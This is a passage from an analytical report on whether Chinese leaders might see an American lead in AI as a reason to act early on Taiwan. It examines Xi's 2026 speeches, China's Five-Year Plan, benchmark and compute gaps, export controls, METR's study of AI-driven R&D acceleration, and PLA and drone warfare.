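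Xi made the fullest public statement on 17 July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In the official English text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he asks "How to get along with thinking machines?" and says that AI is advancing at "a staggering speed". He promises 5,000 training places for developing countries and calls for measures to "forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research centre, writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that this is his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. She adds that he may not mean what AI safety researchers mean, since the party uses "control" for several things, including political control and freedom from foreign technology.

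Xi names the United States only once in that speech, as the place where scientists first proposed AI in 1956. But he objects to countries "overstretching the national security concept", which is probably a complaint about export controls, and he says that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country". He was speaking to foreign guests whom he hoped to win over, so he had reason to sound generous and unafraid, and the speech is a poor guide to his private worries. The two January speeches are better evidence because he gave them to officials who must carry out his policies, though he knew that edited versions might be published.

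### What the government plans and pays for

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030, is China's first since Washington introduced its main chip controls and since ChatGPT was released. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) collects analyses of the plan by several specialists. One of them, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan. The plan refers to "fierce international competition" and to winning the "strategic initiative". According to Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, AI has become "the organizing logic" of a broad industrial transformation, through a programme called AI+ that is meant to bring AI into science, industry, public services and government.

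The plan does mention AGI. Triolo reports that it calls for the country to "explore" AGI's development, in a passage that also promotes agents, embodied intelligence and models that handle images as well as text. "Explore" is a modest verb for a document that elsewhere uses phrases like "storm heavily fortified positions". Johanna Costigan, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, calls the official signals on AGI "tellingly sparse", but thinks their existence may be just as telling.

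Spending decisions are harder to fake than speeches. A government that expected to lose everything within a few years would presumably buy every chip it could get and accept some waste. Beijing has been more selective. When Washington relaxed its ban on selling Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, to China, Chinese officials shunned the chip, according to Tom's Hardware. The same article describes data centres standing idle after local governments overbuilt, and a national plan to sell the surplus capacity. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China finds the same concern about waste in the Five-Year Plan, which takes decisions about new data centres away from local officials and calls for getting more out of the chips China already has.

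None of this proves that Chinese leaders are relaxed. Shunning the H200 may have been a way to guarantee customers for Chinese chipmakers, and a country short of good chips has good reason to use them efficiently. But these policies suit a long contest. China is accepting weaker AI now so that it won't depend on American suppliers later, which would be a strange choice if its leaders thought the contest would be over by 2028.

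### Whether Beijing is pursuing AGI

Specialists disagree about how much AGI matters to Beijing. In October 2025 the Jamestown Foundation argued that pursuing it is a top priority for the party. A 2017 State Council plan already listed "general" AI models and theory among its research topics. In 2020 the Beijing city government and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and in 2023 the city adopted measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI". Shanghai started an AGI programme in April 2025. The State Council's AI+ policy followed in August 2025, with goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035. On Jamestown's account, frontier research and wide adoption are parts of the same strategy, so a push for adoption is not evidence that Beijing is neglecting frontier research.

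Rinehart (2025), in *China's AI Strategy*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from the April 2025 readout. He thinks Chinese policymakers care far more about spreading AI through the economy than about AGI. He also cites a report that most delegates to the 2024 National People's Congress regarded AGI as a distant goal with little connection to China's economic problems, although some delegates had cheered for an AGI "moonshot" the year before. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* calls the story of a US-China race "powerful, yet misleading". Kristy Loke, an independent researcher who wrote about the April readout for the DigiChina forum, thinks Beijing believes it can win by adoption. She points out that after ChatGPT came out, the government worked on nationwide access to data and compute rather than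 putting its main resources behind a few chosen AGI companies.

The evidence for the Jamestown view is strongest in the provinces and weakest among top leaders. The Jamestown Foundation concedes that Xi did not use the term AGI in 2018, and the term does not appear in the April 2025 readout or the published texts of his three 2026 speeches. Some of the other evidence depends on treating anything "general" as AGI. In June 2025, for example, the industry ministry told officials to plan for "general large models" alongside models for particular industries. The Jamestown Foundation takes this instruction as a sign that AGI had become part of national industrial strategy, but "general" here means that a model can do many kinds of task, as ChatGPT can.

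The choice of translation can also change what Xi seems to believe. In April 2025 he used an eight-character phrase, 占领先机、赢得优势, which roughly means to get in early and gain an edge. The Jamestown article translates it first as "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" and later as "gaining the upper hand and securing an advantage". Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology chose "seize this critical moment and win superiority". All of these are defensible, but the word "decisive" comes from the translator, and a reader who sees only the first version might think that Xi believes in a decisive lead.

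The adoption reading also has a weakness. Helen Toner of the same Georgetown centre noticed that the April 2025 readout does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and she thought the Politburo did not seem especially interested in these ideas. The lecturer at the session, Zheng Nanning, works on computer vision and pattern recognition, not on the areas that are booming. But Toner also noticed that the readout leaves out generative AI, large language models and agents. It left these out when Chinese regulators had been writing rules for generative AI and DeepSeek's language models were a source of national pride, so its omission of AGI does not prove much.

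It is also hard to tell what Beijing would do if it had more chips. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the direction Chinese developers have taken to constraints on the industry as well as to Beijing's policy focus. A government that feared American AGI but could not get enough chips to compete might publish much the same plan as one that thought AGI was a fantasy. Either government would tell companies to build useful things with the hardware they had.

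The texts best fit a position between the two readings. Chinese leaders want their companies at the frontier and do not oppose AGI, but they organise policy around uses of AI that bring benefits sooner. Costigan wrote similarly in 2025 that policymakers seemed "tacitly supportive" of AGI as long as it was economically useful and had basic safety mechanisms. Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for comprehensive push in AI innovation, application* (2026) reports that Premier Li Qiang likewise called in February 2026 for progress in innovation, industrial growth and application together.

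Even if the Jamestown Foundation is right, Beijing may not be in a hurry. If China's leaders expected the first country with AGI to dominate the rest within months, they would have little use for a goal set for 2035.

### Whether an American lead would be decisive, and whether it affects Taiwan

Fear of an American monopoly on AGI could give Beijing a reason to attack early, but merely wanting AGI could not. At an event in Washington in 2025, Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked why AI had not already done more to destabilise relations between the United States and China. He said that if he were Xi and heard what American AI companies were predicting, he would find even a tenuous American lead "nearly intolerable". According to Rinehart, the panel largely left the question unanswered. Rinehart thinks Chinese policymakers are concerned with other things.

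Triolo thinks that Chinese leaders feel something like what Krejsa described. In the DigiChina forum on the April 2025 session, he wrote that they had a growing sense that the United States meant to race to AGI, gain a "decisive strategic advantage" over China and use it. He added that they probably saw falling behind in AI as an existential threat. If he is right, L is large. Triolo follows Chinese technology policy closely, and public statements by American officials and executives give Beijing grounds for such a suspicion. But he quotes no party document to support his view, and the readout he was discussing contains nothing about American intentions. He is making an informed guess about why Xi emphasizes chips and self-reliance. There are also more ordinary explanations, since Xi wanted China to make its own key technologies long before anyone in Washington talked about winning a race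 to AGI.

The closest thing to closing-window language comes from a state-media commentary, Huanqiu's *开局之年首次考察,习近平总书记关注科技自立自强* (2026), published after Xi visited a technology park in Beijing in February 2026. According to the commentary, China must not fall back into a pattern of catching up, falling behind and catching up again, and it must seize a historic opportunity to change lanes and overtake. The language is urgent, but the opportunity is to lead in new technologies, and the remedy is more research. The pattern described also implies that China can recover from falling behind.

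Xi does not say in any of these speeches and readouts that an American lead in AI would be decisive or permanent, nor does he connect AI with the timing of action on Taiwan. He raised both subjects only in his New Year's Eve address at the end of 2025. Fortune's *Xi touts China's AI, chip wins in triumphant New Year's speech* (2025) describes him celebrating the country's progress in AI and chips. In a separate passage, he said that nothing could stop the historical trend towards unification. He expressed confidence about both subjects without linking them.

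Older statements seem to follow the same pattern. In *习近平关于人工智能重要论述的形成逻辑、核心要义及实践方略*, Yang (2024) sorts Xi's statements on AI up to then under four main headings: strategic opportunity, benefits to other fields, ethics, and people's livelihoods. War with Taiwan is not among the survey's themes. Yang teaches at a school of Marxism and writes in the party's approved style, so the survey reflects what the party wants to emphasise.

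These texts are all civilian and make up a small part of what the party publishes about AI. The PLA has its own journals and its own doctrine on AI in war. If anyone in China has argued in print that American AI makes an early attack on Taiwan necessary, it was most likely a military author, and Xi's speeches to civilians don't show whether one has. Classified assessments could also contain this argument.

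### Chinese scholars who expect the American boom to fail

Some people close to the Chinese government know the American argument about AGI well and reject it. Di Dongsheng, a deputy dean at Renmin University in Beijing, often meets officials from the foreign ministry and the main economic planning agency. In his September 2025 essay *China's AI Strategy*, he compares American AI companies to Daoists who seek immortality. He writes that they believe their models will one day reach sudden enlightenment, evolve faster and faster, and deliver a "dimension reduction strike". The phrase comes from Liu Cixin's science-fiction novels and describes an advanced civilisation crushing a less advanced one, which is a fair summary of what American strategists mean by a decisive strategic advantage.

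Di thinks this moment may never come, because AI might keep getting closer without reaching it. He also thinks the money will run out. He sees little prospect of profit for most well-known AI companies other than Nvidia, and Nvidia's financial dealings with its own customers remind him of the internet bubble of 1999. He expects the mania to peak and collapse between 2026 and 2030. He says Chinese companies earn money from customers in mines, ports, hospitals and factories, and so depend less on investors' hopes.

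He still expects AI to change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. He thinks the United States is only slightly ahead, and that China can undermine an American monopoly by giving its models away and by using subsidies and diplomatic pressure to get other countries to adopt Chinese AI. In the worked example, this would be one of the peaceful ways to reduce L.

Wang (2025), a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai, is confident for another reason. He wrote in *AI 时代的技术突破与风险反思* in March 2025 that the United States had long set the direction of AI because it started early and had capital, but that DeepSeek had now put that monopoly in doubt. He based this on what Chinese companies had already done, and his argument did not depend on the American boom collapsing.

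If China's leaders agree with Di, they have a strong reason to wait, because they would expect the United States to be weaker in 2030 than it is now. Xi's advice to stay steady and avoid burning money is compatible with that view, but a leader who simply disliked waste could give the same advice. It is also unclear how many officials share Di's forecast. Arcesati, who wrote an introduction to the translation, agrees that the leadership seems to favour a pragmatic approach. But she also thinks Xi has a "messianic" belief that AI can fix all of China's problems, and she suggests that China may have a bubble of its own.

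This kind of confidence could also disappear quickly. AI has advanced a great deal since Di wrote, and one of his examples, that some firms had found AI slower than human programmers, is already out of date. Leaders who had worried about American AI for years would adjust their estimate of L a little with each new model, but leaders who had counted on a crash might have to revise it all at once, perhaps after an American system did something with obvious military uses. Sudden shifts are the dangerous ones in Powell's model. The leaders' present calm is therefore better evidence about what they will do in the next year than about what they would do in 2029 if the crash had not come.

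## Measuring the American lead in AI

The United States is months ahead of China in published models. It is much further ahead in computing power, because Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, produces only a small fraction of what Nvidia does. Officials in Beijing could therefore conclude that China is keeping up or falling behind, depending on whether they look at models or chips.

### How analysts turn test scores into months

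A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks for comparing AI models. The best models soon get almost everything on a benchmark right, which makes it useless for telling them apart. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines dozens of benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on it.

The simplest way to measure the lag in time is to find when an American model first reached the Chinese model's score. If an American model first scored 150 in August 2025, a Chinese model that reached 150 in February 2026 would be six months behind. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Every model that led the index in that period was American.

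That calculation predates the Chinese releases of summer 2026. A somewhat newer one compares closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so this comparison roughly approximates the gap between the countries. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average lag of four months since January 2026, up from three in the same group's October 2025 study. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware) says a Mozilla report also found a four-month lag.

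The gap that Edwards and Emberson found looks larger when measured in points. It averaged 8 points, and Epoch AI calculates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. At that pace, a gain of 8 points takes nearly seven months, not four. The most likely explanation is that the leaders improved unusually fast in early 2026, so they gained more than usual in four months. The difference in ability can therefore grow while the lag in months stays the same.

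Percentages, by contrast, can make the lead look too small. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the distance between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely", and Business Today (2026) gives the underlying figure as an American lead of 2.7% in March 2026. On Epoch's index, 2.7% of a score of 150 would be about 4 points, or three and a half months of progress. This conversion is only an illustration, since Stanford's figure does not come from that index, but it shows that a gap described as almost closed may be much the same as one described as four months.

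### What Kimi K3 changed

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, announced Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model yet. Moonshot claimed that it performed "competitively" with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, then the most advanced model widely available (Gordon, 2026, in Fortune). Until then, American officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind (Axios, *China just erased America's AI lead*, 2026). In April the US government's testing centre had estimated that DeepSeek's newest model was eight months behind. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts now thought K3 could narrow the gap to "weeks".

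Moonshot's own results for K3 were more modest than the headlines. Of the 35 benchmarks the company published, K3 beat an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, and Fable 5 on only 12, according to a count by scaling01 (2026) in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Companies choose which results to publish, and Axios cautioned in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that early scores might overstate how reliably K3 does real work.

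Claims that the American lead was a matter of weeks also depended on which release they counted from. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, five weeks before K3, but selected organisations had been using Claude Mythos Preview, a model of the same class, since April. Even if K3 had fully matched Fable 5, China would have been about three months behind the first American model of that class.

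Later evidence also points to a lead of about three months. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported in December that Moonshot's next model, K3.1 Pro, had reached the level of a closed American model within 93 days. By then the best American models had improved, and K3.1 Pro trailed them by 11 to 12 points on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. K3 cut China's lag to the short end of its usual range, or slightly below, but did not erase the American lead.

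### Unreleased models and distillation

Comparisons of public models can understate the American lead, as Mythos Preview shows. The leading American companies use their best models internally before selling them, and sometimes don't sell them at all. If a company keeps a model to itself for three months and a Chinese rival matches it four months after release, the true lag is seven months, unless the Chinese company was also holding back a model. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with one jump and otherwise steady progress, but that including its internal models makes an acceleration hard to deny.

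Distillation also complicates the estimate. A developer can put millions of questions to an American model and train its own model on the answers, which is much cheaper than developing the same skills from scratch. According to a blog post by the software company Miraflow, Anthropic accused Moonshot in February 2026 of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts, and made similar accusations against DeepSeek and a third Chinese company, MiniMax. Reuters reported in November 2026 that one American official called distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

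Distillation does not make a model's scores false, since a model that learned to program by imitating Claude can still program. However, it changes what the scores imply about the future, because a developer that relies on copying can get close to the leader but needs other methods to overtake it. The developer will also fall further behind if the leader blocks its accounts or stops releasing its best models.

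### Chinese and American computing power

No Chinese company publishes a full list of its chips, so outsiders have to estimate what each one has. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye identified the cooling units on each building in satellite images, estimated how much heat the units could remove, and inferred how much power the equipment inside could draw. They then used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably there.

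Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the Horinger data centre has about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. Together these are equivalent to 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit. That is roughly 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. The estimate's 90% range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, and even the top of that range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. The paper projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 in early 2028, when one more building should open.

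China's total supply of domestic chips is also small, which limits its ability to make up for small sites by building many of them. By Cottier and Bye's figures, Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, each equivalent to about 0.76 of an H100. Together they would equal about 690,000 H100s, or three-fifths of Colossus 2. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia.

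Huawei's main bottleneck at present is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to fall from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, as Chinese production grows. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to rise from nearly 3 times to 9. Multiplying the two suggests that the total computing power Huawei can produce with Chinese-made memory would roughly double relative to Nvidia's, but from a very low base, and the absolute gap would keep growing.

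Chinese companies have made up much of the shortage by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. The Russian trade publication ServerNews, in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), reports an estimate that they will have remote access to the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure exceeds the combined computing power of all the 910C chips Huawei had sold by March. Renting helps explain how Chinese models could stay within months of American ones with so few Chinese chips, but it left Chinese developers exposed to a change in American rules.

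### Export controls from 2022 to 2026

The main changes to the controls were:

- October 2022. The Biden administration barred sales to China of AI chips above set limits on performance and of the tools for making advanced chips. Nvidia responded with slightly slower versions for the Chinese market.
- October 2023. New limits caught those versions too. Nvidia designed a much weaker chip, the H20, to stay within them.
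- December 2024. The controls were extended to high-bandwidth memory, now Huawei's bottleneck.
- April to August 2025. The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 and then allowed them again. Nvidia sold none in China in the quarter that ended in July, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, which also reports a Huawei executive's claim that Chinese firms had largely overcome the American curbs.
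- December 2025. Trump said he would allow sales of the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that 3 million of these chips would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. As the previous section described, Chinese officials shunned the chip.
- November 2026. The Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced American chips through data centres in third countries.

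The last of these steps came during an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Overseas data centres serving Chinese companies must now identify their end users (Tang 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Sellers also need additional licences to send chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries where Washington sees a high risk of diversion. Nvidia has stopped shipping the H200 to China.

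Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that everyone in China now had less advanced computing power and that the company's next models would probably take longer to train, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). The article cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented chips could have provided a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. American AI companies are also cracking down on distillation, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the combined effect as a sudden threat to Chinese developers.

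### Whether American progress is speeding up

The best public evidence that the American lead might grow comes from a study of one company, Anthropic. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks there in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

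METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models at 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. But the estimate falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026), and that figure may be more relevant for comparing countries. Outsiders also cannot check the whole case, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

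The blogger nostalgebraist offers a less dramatic explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it began training models to reason, and Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. These could be the same one-off gain, reaching Anthropic a year later. The explanation matters for China because Chinese developers can copy a training method, and one that helped two American companies should help them as well. A research effort that runs large numbers of AI agents would be harder to copy because the agents need chips.

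A second piece of evidence concerns pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

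A sevenfold acceleration in loss does not mean that ability improved seven times faster. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss leaves out the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Epoch's index shows no matching break. METR's researchers suggested in December that models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The LessWrong contributor gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI fixed its pretraining after two years of trouble and got the benefit of two years of research at once. If so, the rapid improvement in loss may not last.

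### Whether a lead of months could become permanent

Faster progress in the United States does not necessarily leave China further behind. The outcome depends on whether Chinese developers can get the same help from AI. Suppose China is six months behind when American progress doubles in speed. If Chinese progress continues at the old pace, China will be nine months behind after a year, and the difference in ability will have tripled, from six months' worth of progress at the old pace to 18. If Chinese progress also doubles in speed, the lag will shrink to three months and the difference in ability will stay the same.

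Chinese labs have good models, since K3 and its successors can also write code and run experiments. But they have fewer chips, both for running AI models as researchers and for testing the ideas those models produce. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the feedback loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour produces more total research, and more research produces better models. He thinks the evidence from Anthropic greatly strengthens the case for the first link but only slightly strengthens the case for the second, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow the whole loop later.

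Such a shortage would slow American companies too, but it would probably slow China first, so its effect on the gap is hard to predict. If computing power soon limits progress everywhere, the United States keeps its advantage in chips but never gets the runaway acceleration that would make it impossible to catch. If labour matters more than computing power, progress could accelerate much further, but a country with fewer chips could also take part. A permanent lead is most likely between these two cases, if AI researchers are very productive but only a country with very many chips can run enough of them.

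Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic AI-driven acceleration, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the policy's early-warning line. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold for acceleration, based on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed. A worried official in Beijing could cite that filing, but it doesn't show whether Chinese companies would be left behind.

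### Why China might stay close

China has stayed within 14 months of the United States in AI since 2023, despite several rounds of US controls designed to prevent this. Ideas spread through published research and use of the models, and the leader has to find out what works first. Chinese companies also publish their best models, so each can build on the others' work. Fortune (2026) describes Chinese models as competitive with American ones in capability and much cheaper, which brings in customers and revenue.

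China also has a large advantage in electricity. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, argue that its huge power-station building programme could help it narrow the gap. According to Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, China has more than 24 gigawatts of data centres, compared with 56 in the United States. That is a far better ratio than it has in chips. Cheap power makes inefficient chips more affordable to run, but it cannot replace missing ones. At Horinger, chips seem to be a tighter limit than power. The site uses about 170 megawatts, 18% of what Epoch AI estimates for Colossus 2, but has only 7% of Colossus 2's computing power.

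Chinese chips are also becoming more useful. When SemiAnalysis examined Huawei's production in 2025, DeepSeek still ran most of its service on Western hardware. According to TechNode, DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for one of its models. Training models is harder to move to Chinese chips than running them, because the chips' software is unstable and poorly documented. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for several years, but says they can train on Chinese ones at a higher cost.

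China's record of keeping up since 2023 is the strongest part of this case, but China relied on rented Nvidia chips and, to a disputed extent, on distillation. Washington and the American companies acted against both in November 2026. Past controls leaked, and these may too. Even so, China's record with that access is weaker evidence of how it would do without it.

### What Beijing could infer

A careful analyst in Beijing who looked only at published models would infer a stable gap. The lag has moved up and down since 2023 without a lasting trend, and the narrowing after Kimi K3 was real but smaller than it first appeared. The evidence on chips is less comforting, because the absolute gap is growing and the new rules threaten China's largest foreign source of supply. Overall, there is more reason to expect a widening gap than there was in the summer of 2026, but no more reason to expect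 a permanent one.

Chinese leaders have access to information the public lacks, including their own companies' unreleased models and the number of smuggled chips in the country. They know less about what American companies have not released, and METR's redactions show how much of that is secret. An official who already fears American AI could assume the worst about what is hidden, while one who shares Di Dongsheng's view that the American boom will collapse could dismiss METR's findings as advertising.

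Chinese models trained under the November restrictions will probably start to appear in 2027, and their scores will show whether the lag has moved outside its old range. Beijing has a reason to wait for those results before deciding that it is running out of time, unless it expects an American breakthrough sooner.

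## Judging what AI would change in a war over Taiwan

An American lead of a few months in AI models gives Beijing a military reason to hurry only if it would change the outcome of a war. In the worked example, American AI would have to lower q(later), the chance that a later attack succeeds, or raise L by giving Washington a way to coerce China itself. The effect on q(later) depends on which AI capabilities reach the ships, missiles and command posts around the Taiwan Strait, while the effect on L depends largely on whether AI could overcome China's nuclear deterrent.

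### How long a model takes to reach the battlefield

Armed forces already use AI in war. The American military struck more than 13,000 targets in its war on Iran, and it used AI to combine intelligence, rank targets and plan strikes, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). The article predicts that over the next few years armed forces will adopt AI agents, which act rather than only advise.

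Planning software of this kind can run in headquarters with good network connections, but getting AI into weapons and front-line units takes longer. The Cipher Brief, an American security news site, reports that armed forces need years to turn a new AI technology into an advantage in battle, and calls a lead of a few months "effectively meaningless" for military purposes.

Procurement takes up some of that time. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on classified American networks, but it refused to waive its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then designated it a supply-chain risk, and The Next Web reported that an appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026. OpenAI's Pentagon contract offers its models only through the cloud, so the military can't build them into weapons or field equipment. An enemy would also try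 to cut the connection early in a war. The US Army began a project in March 2026 to develop AI that works with poor communications, but the project is still at an early stage.

Hardware takes longer to buy. In August 2023 the Pentagon promised that its Replicator programme would field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. According to news reports, only hundreds had been delivered by the deadline.

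Military AI also needs data about the kind of war it will be used in. China has not fought a major war since 1979, and FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots* (2025) describes Beijing's hope that predictive models can make up for the PLA's lack of combat experience. But without that experience, the PLA has little to check the models against. American forces have recent combat data from Iran, but Iran is a much weaker opponent than China.

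Then people have to learn to use the system, and commanders have to reorganise around it. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, finds that the technology is advancing faster than the testing and training that American troops need before they will trust it. PLA writers worry that their commanders understand too little about AI.

Nobody has good figures for each of these stages. A fair guess from these cases is that new planning software can reach a headquarters within months, new drones take two years or more to arrive in quantity, and training and doctrine add further years. Small differences in the speed of adoption can erase a lead in AI models. If the United States gets a capability six months before China but takes three years to field it, and China takes two and a half, both forces have it at the same time. Aaron Estes, a former American defence official, told The Cipher Brief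 that a three-month gap "can disappear quickly" if the other side is better at putting AI to use.

### What the PLA has built so far

Intelligentized warfare is the PLA's term for war in which AI shapes command, weapons and decisions. Xi described it in 2020 as the last of three steps in modernising the PLA, after acquiring modern weapons and connecting them through information networks. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles from 16 journals and newspapers linked to the PLA, published between January 2024 and July 2025. Much of this writing is about kill chains, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

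Two members of an air-defence brigade in the Eastern Theater Command, which would lead a campaign against Taiwan, propose that the military stop assigning weapons to targets in advance. Software would instead issue a live list of targets, compare the weapons within reach and assign one to each target, much as a taxi app matches drivers to passengers.

The PLA has publicly shown more modest capabilities. Footage shows its GJ-11 drone flying with a crewed J-20 fighter. In January 2026 state television reported that researchers at a PLA university were testing software that lets one operator control more than 200 drones. Local army, navy and air force units say they use AI to manage warehouses. But Wang and colleagues judge that drone swarms are still in development, and PLA logistics researchers concede that they cannot yet rely on AI to direct supplies in battle. These are mostly the PLA's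 own accounts, and some of its best systems may be secret.

PLA authors write about AGI, unlike Xi in his published speeches. *PLA Daily translation*, on the forum LessWrong, presents "Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI", an article from the PLA's official newspaper of 21 January 2025. However, the themes Wang and colleagues found were kill chains, logistics and the PLA's own weaknesses, not a race to act before the United States pulls ahead. One professor at a PLA university hopes that AI will create "a new generational gap" with the armed forces of developed countries, in China's favour, and an officer who believes that has a reason to wait.

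### Large numbers of drones

RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) offers a way to work out who would gain from military AI. It divides war into contests between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, centralised and decentralised command, and cyber offence and defence. The framework covers war in general, so its lessons for Taiwan depend on the geography of the Strait and the kind of attack.

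The team models the effect of quantity with an old equation called the Lanchester square law. It assumes that every unit can fire at every enemy unit, and measures a force's strength as the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* gives the example of 300 aircraft, each nine times as lethal as an enemy drone, fighting 950 cheap drones. The aircraft have a strength of 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones 950² = 902,500, so the drones win, with about 300 left.

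Large air fleets used to be expensive because every aircraft needed a trained pilot. The RAND team estimates that a crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental American Valkyrie would. At those prices, the 950 drones would cost as much as 202 J-20s, about a third less than the 300 aircraft they defeat. The calculation leaves out range, and cheap drones often cannot fly far.

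China has the advantage in both range and production near its own coast. Wang and colleagues describe the country as a global leader in producing cheap drones. American drones would have to cross the Pacific, and Taiwan would have to fight largely with what it had stockpiled, because an island under attack is difficult to resupply.

But an invasion fleet is an unusually good target. It has to carry troops and vehicles across at least 130 kilometres of water and unload them at the few places where a landing is practical. The defenders only have to sink or cripple enough of the ships, and can launch drones from trucks scattered around the island. James Fearon, whose theory of preventive war was described earlier, guesses that AI would favour defenders in general, because attackers must expose themselves to advance. Better targeting would help those firing at the advancing force at least as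 much as those firing to protect it.

A landing would expose China's ships to attack, while a blockade would expose the ships Taiwan needs for fuel and other supplies. Drones and better targeting could therefore make a landing harder for China but a blockade easier.

American commanders have planned to use drones against a landing fleet. Admiral Samuel Paparo, as head of American forces in the Indo-Pacific, told the Washington Post in 2024 that he wanted to turn the Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" that would hold up the PLA for a month while other forces arrived. The Pentagon has since set up a larger effort called Drone Dominance. *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (Osburg, Lathrop et al., 2026) argues that large numbers of cheap, expendable systems could let American forces deter or defeat a major power whose forces are larger. Taiwan's defence ministry announced in July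 2025 that it would buy almost 50,000 drones in 2026 and 2027. Because Replicator was delayed, Beijing has reason to wait and see how many of these drones arrive.

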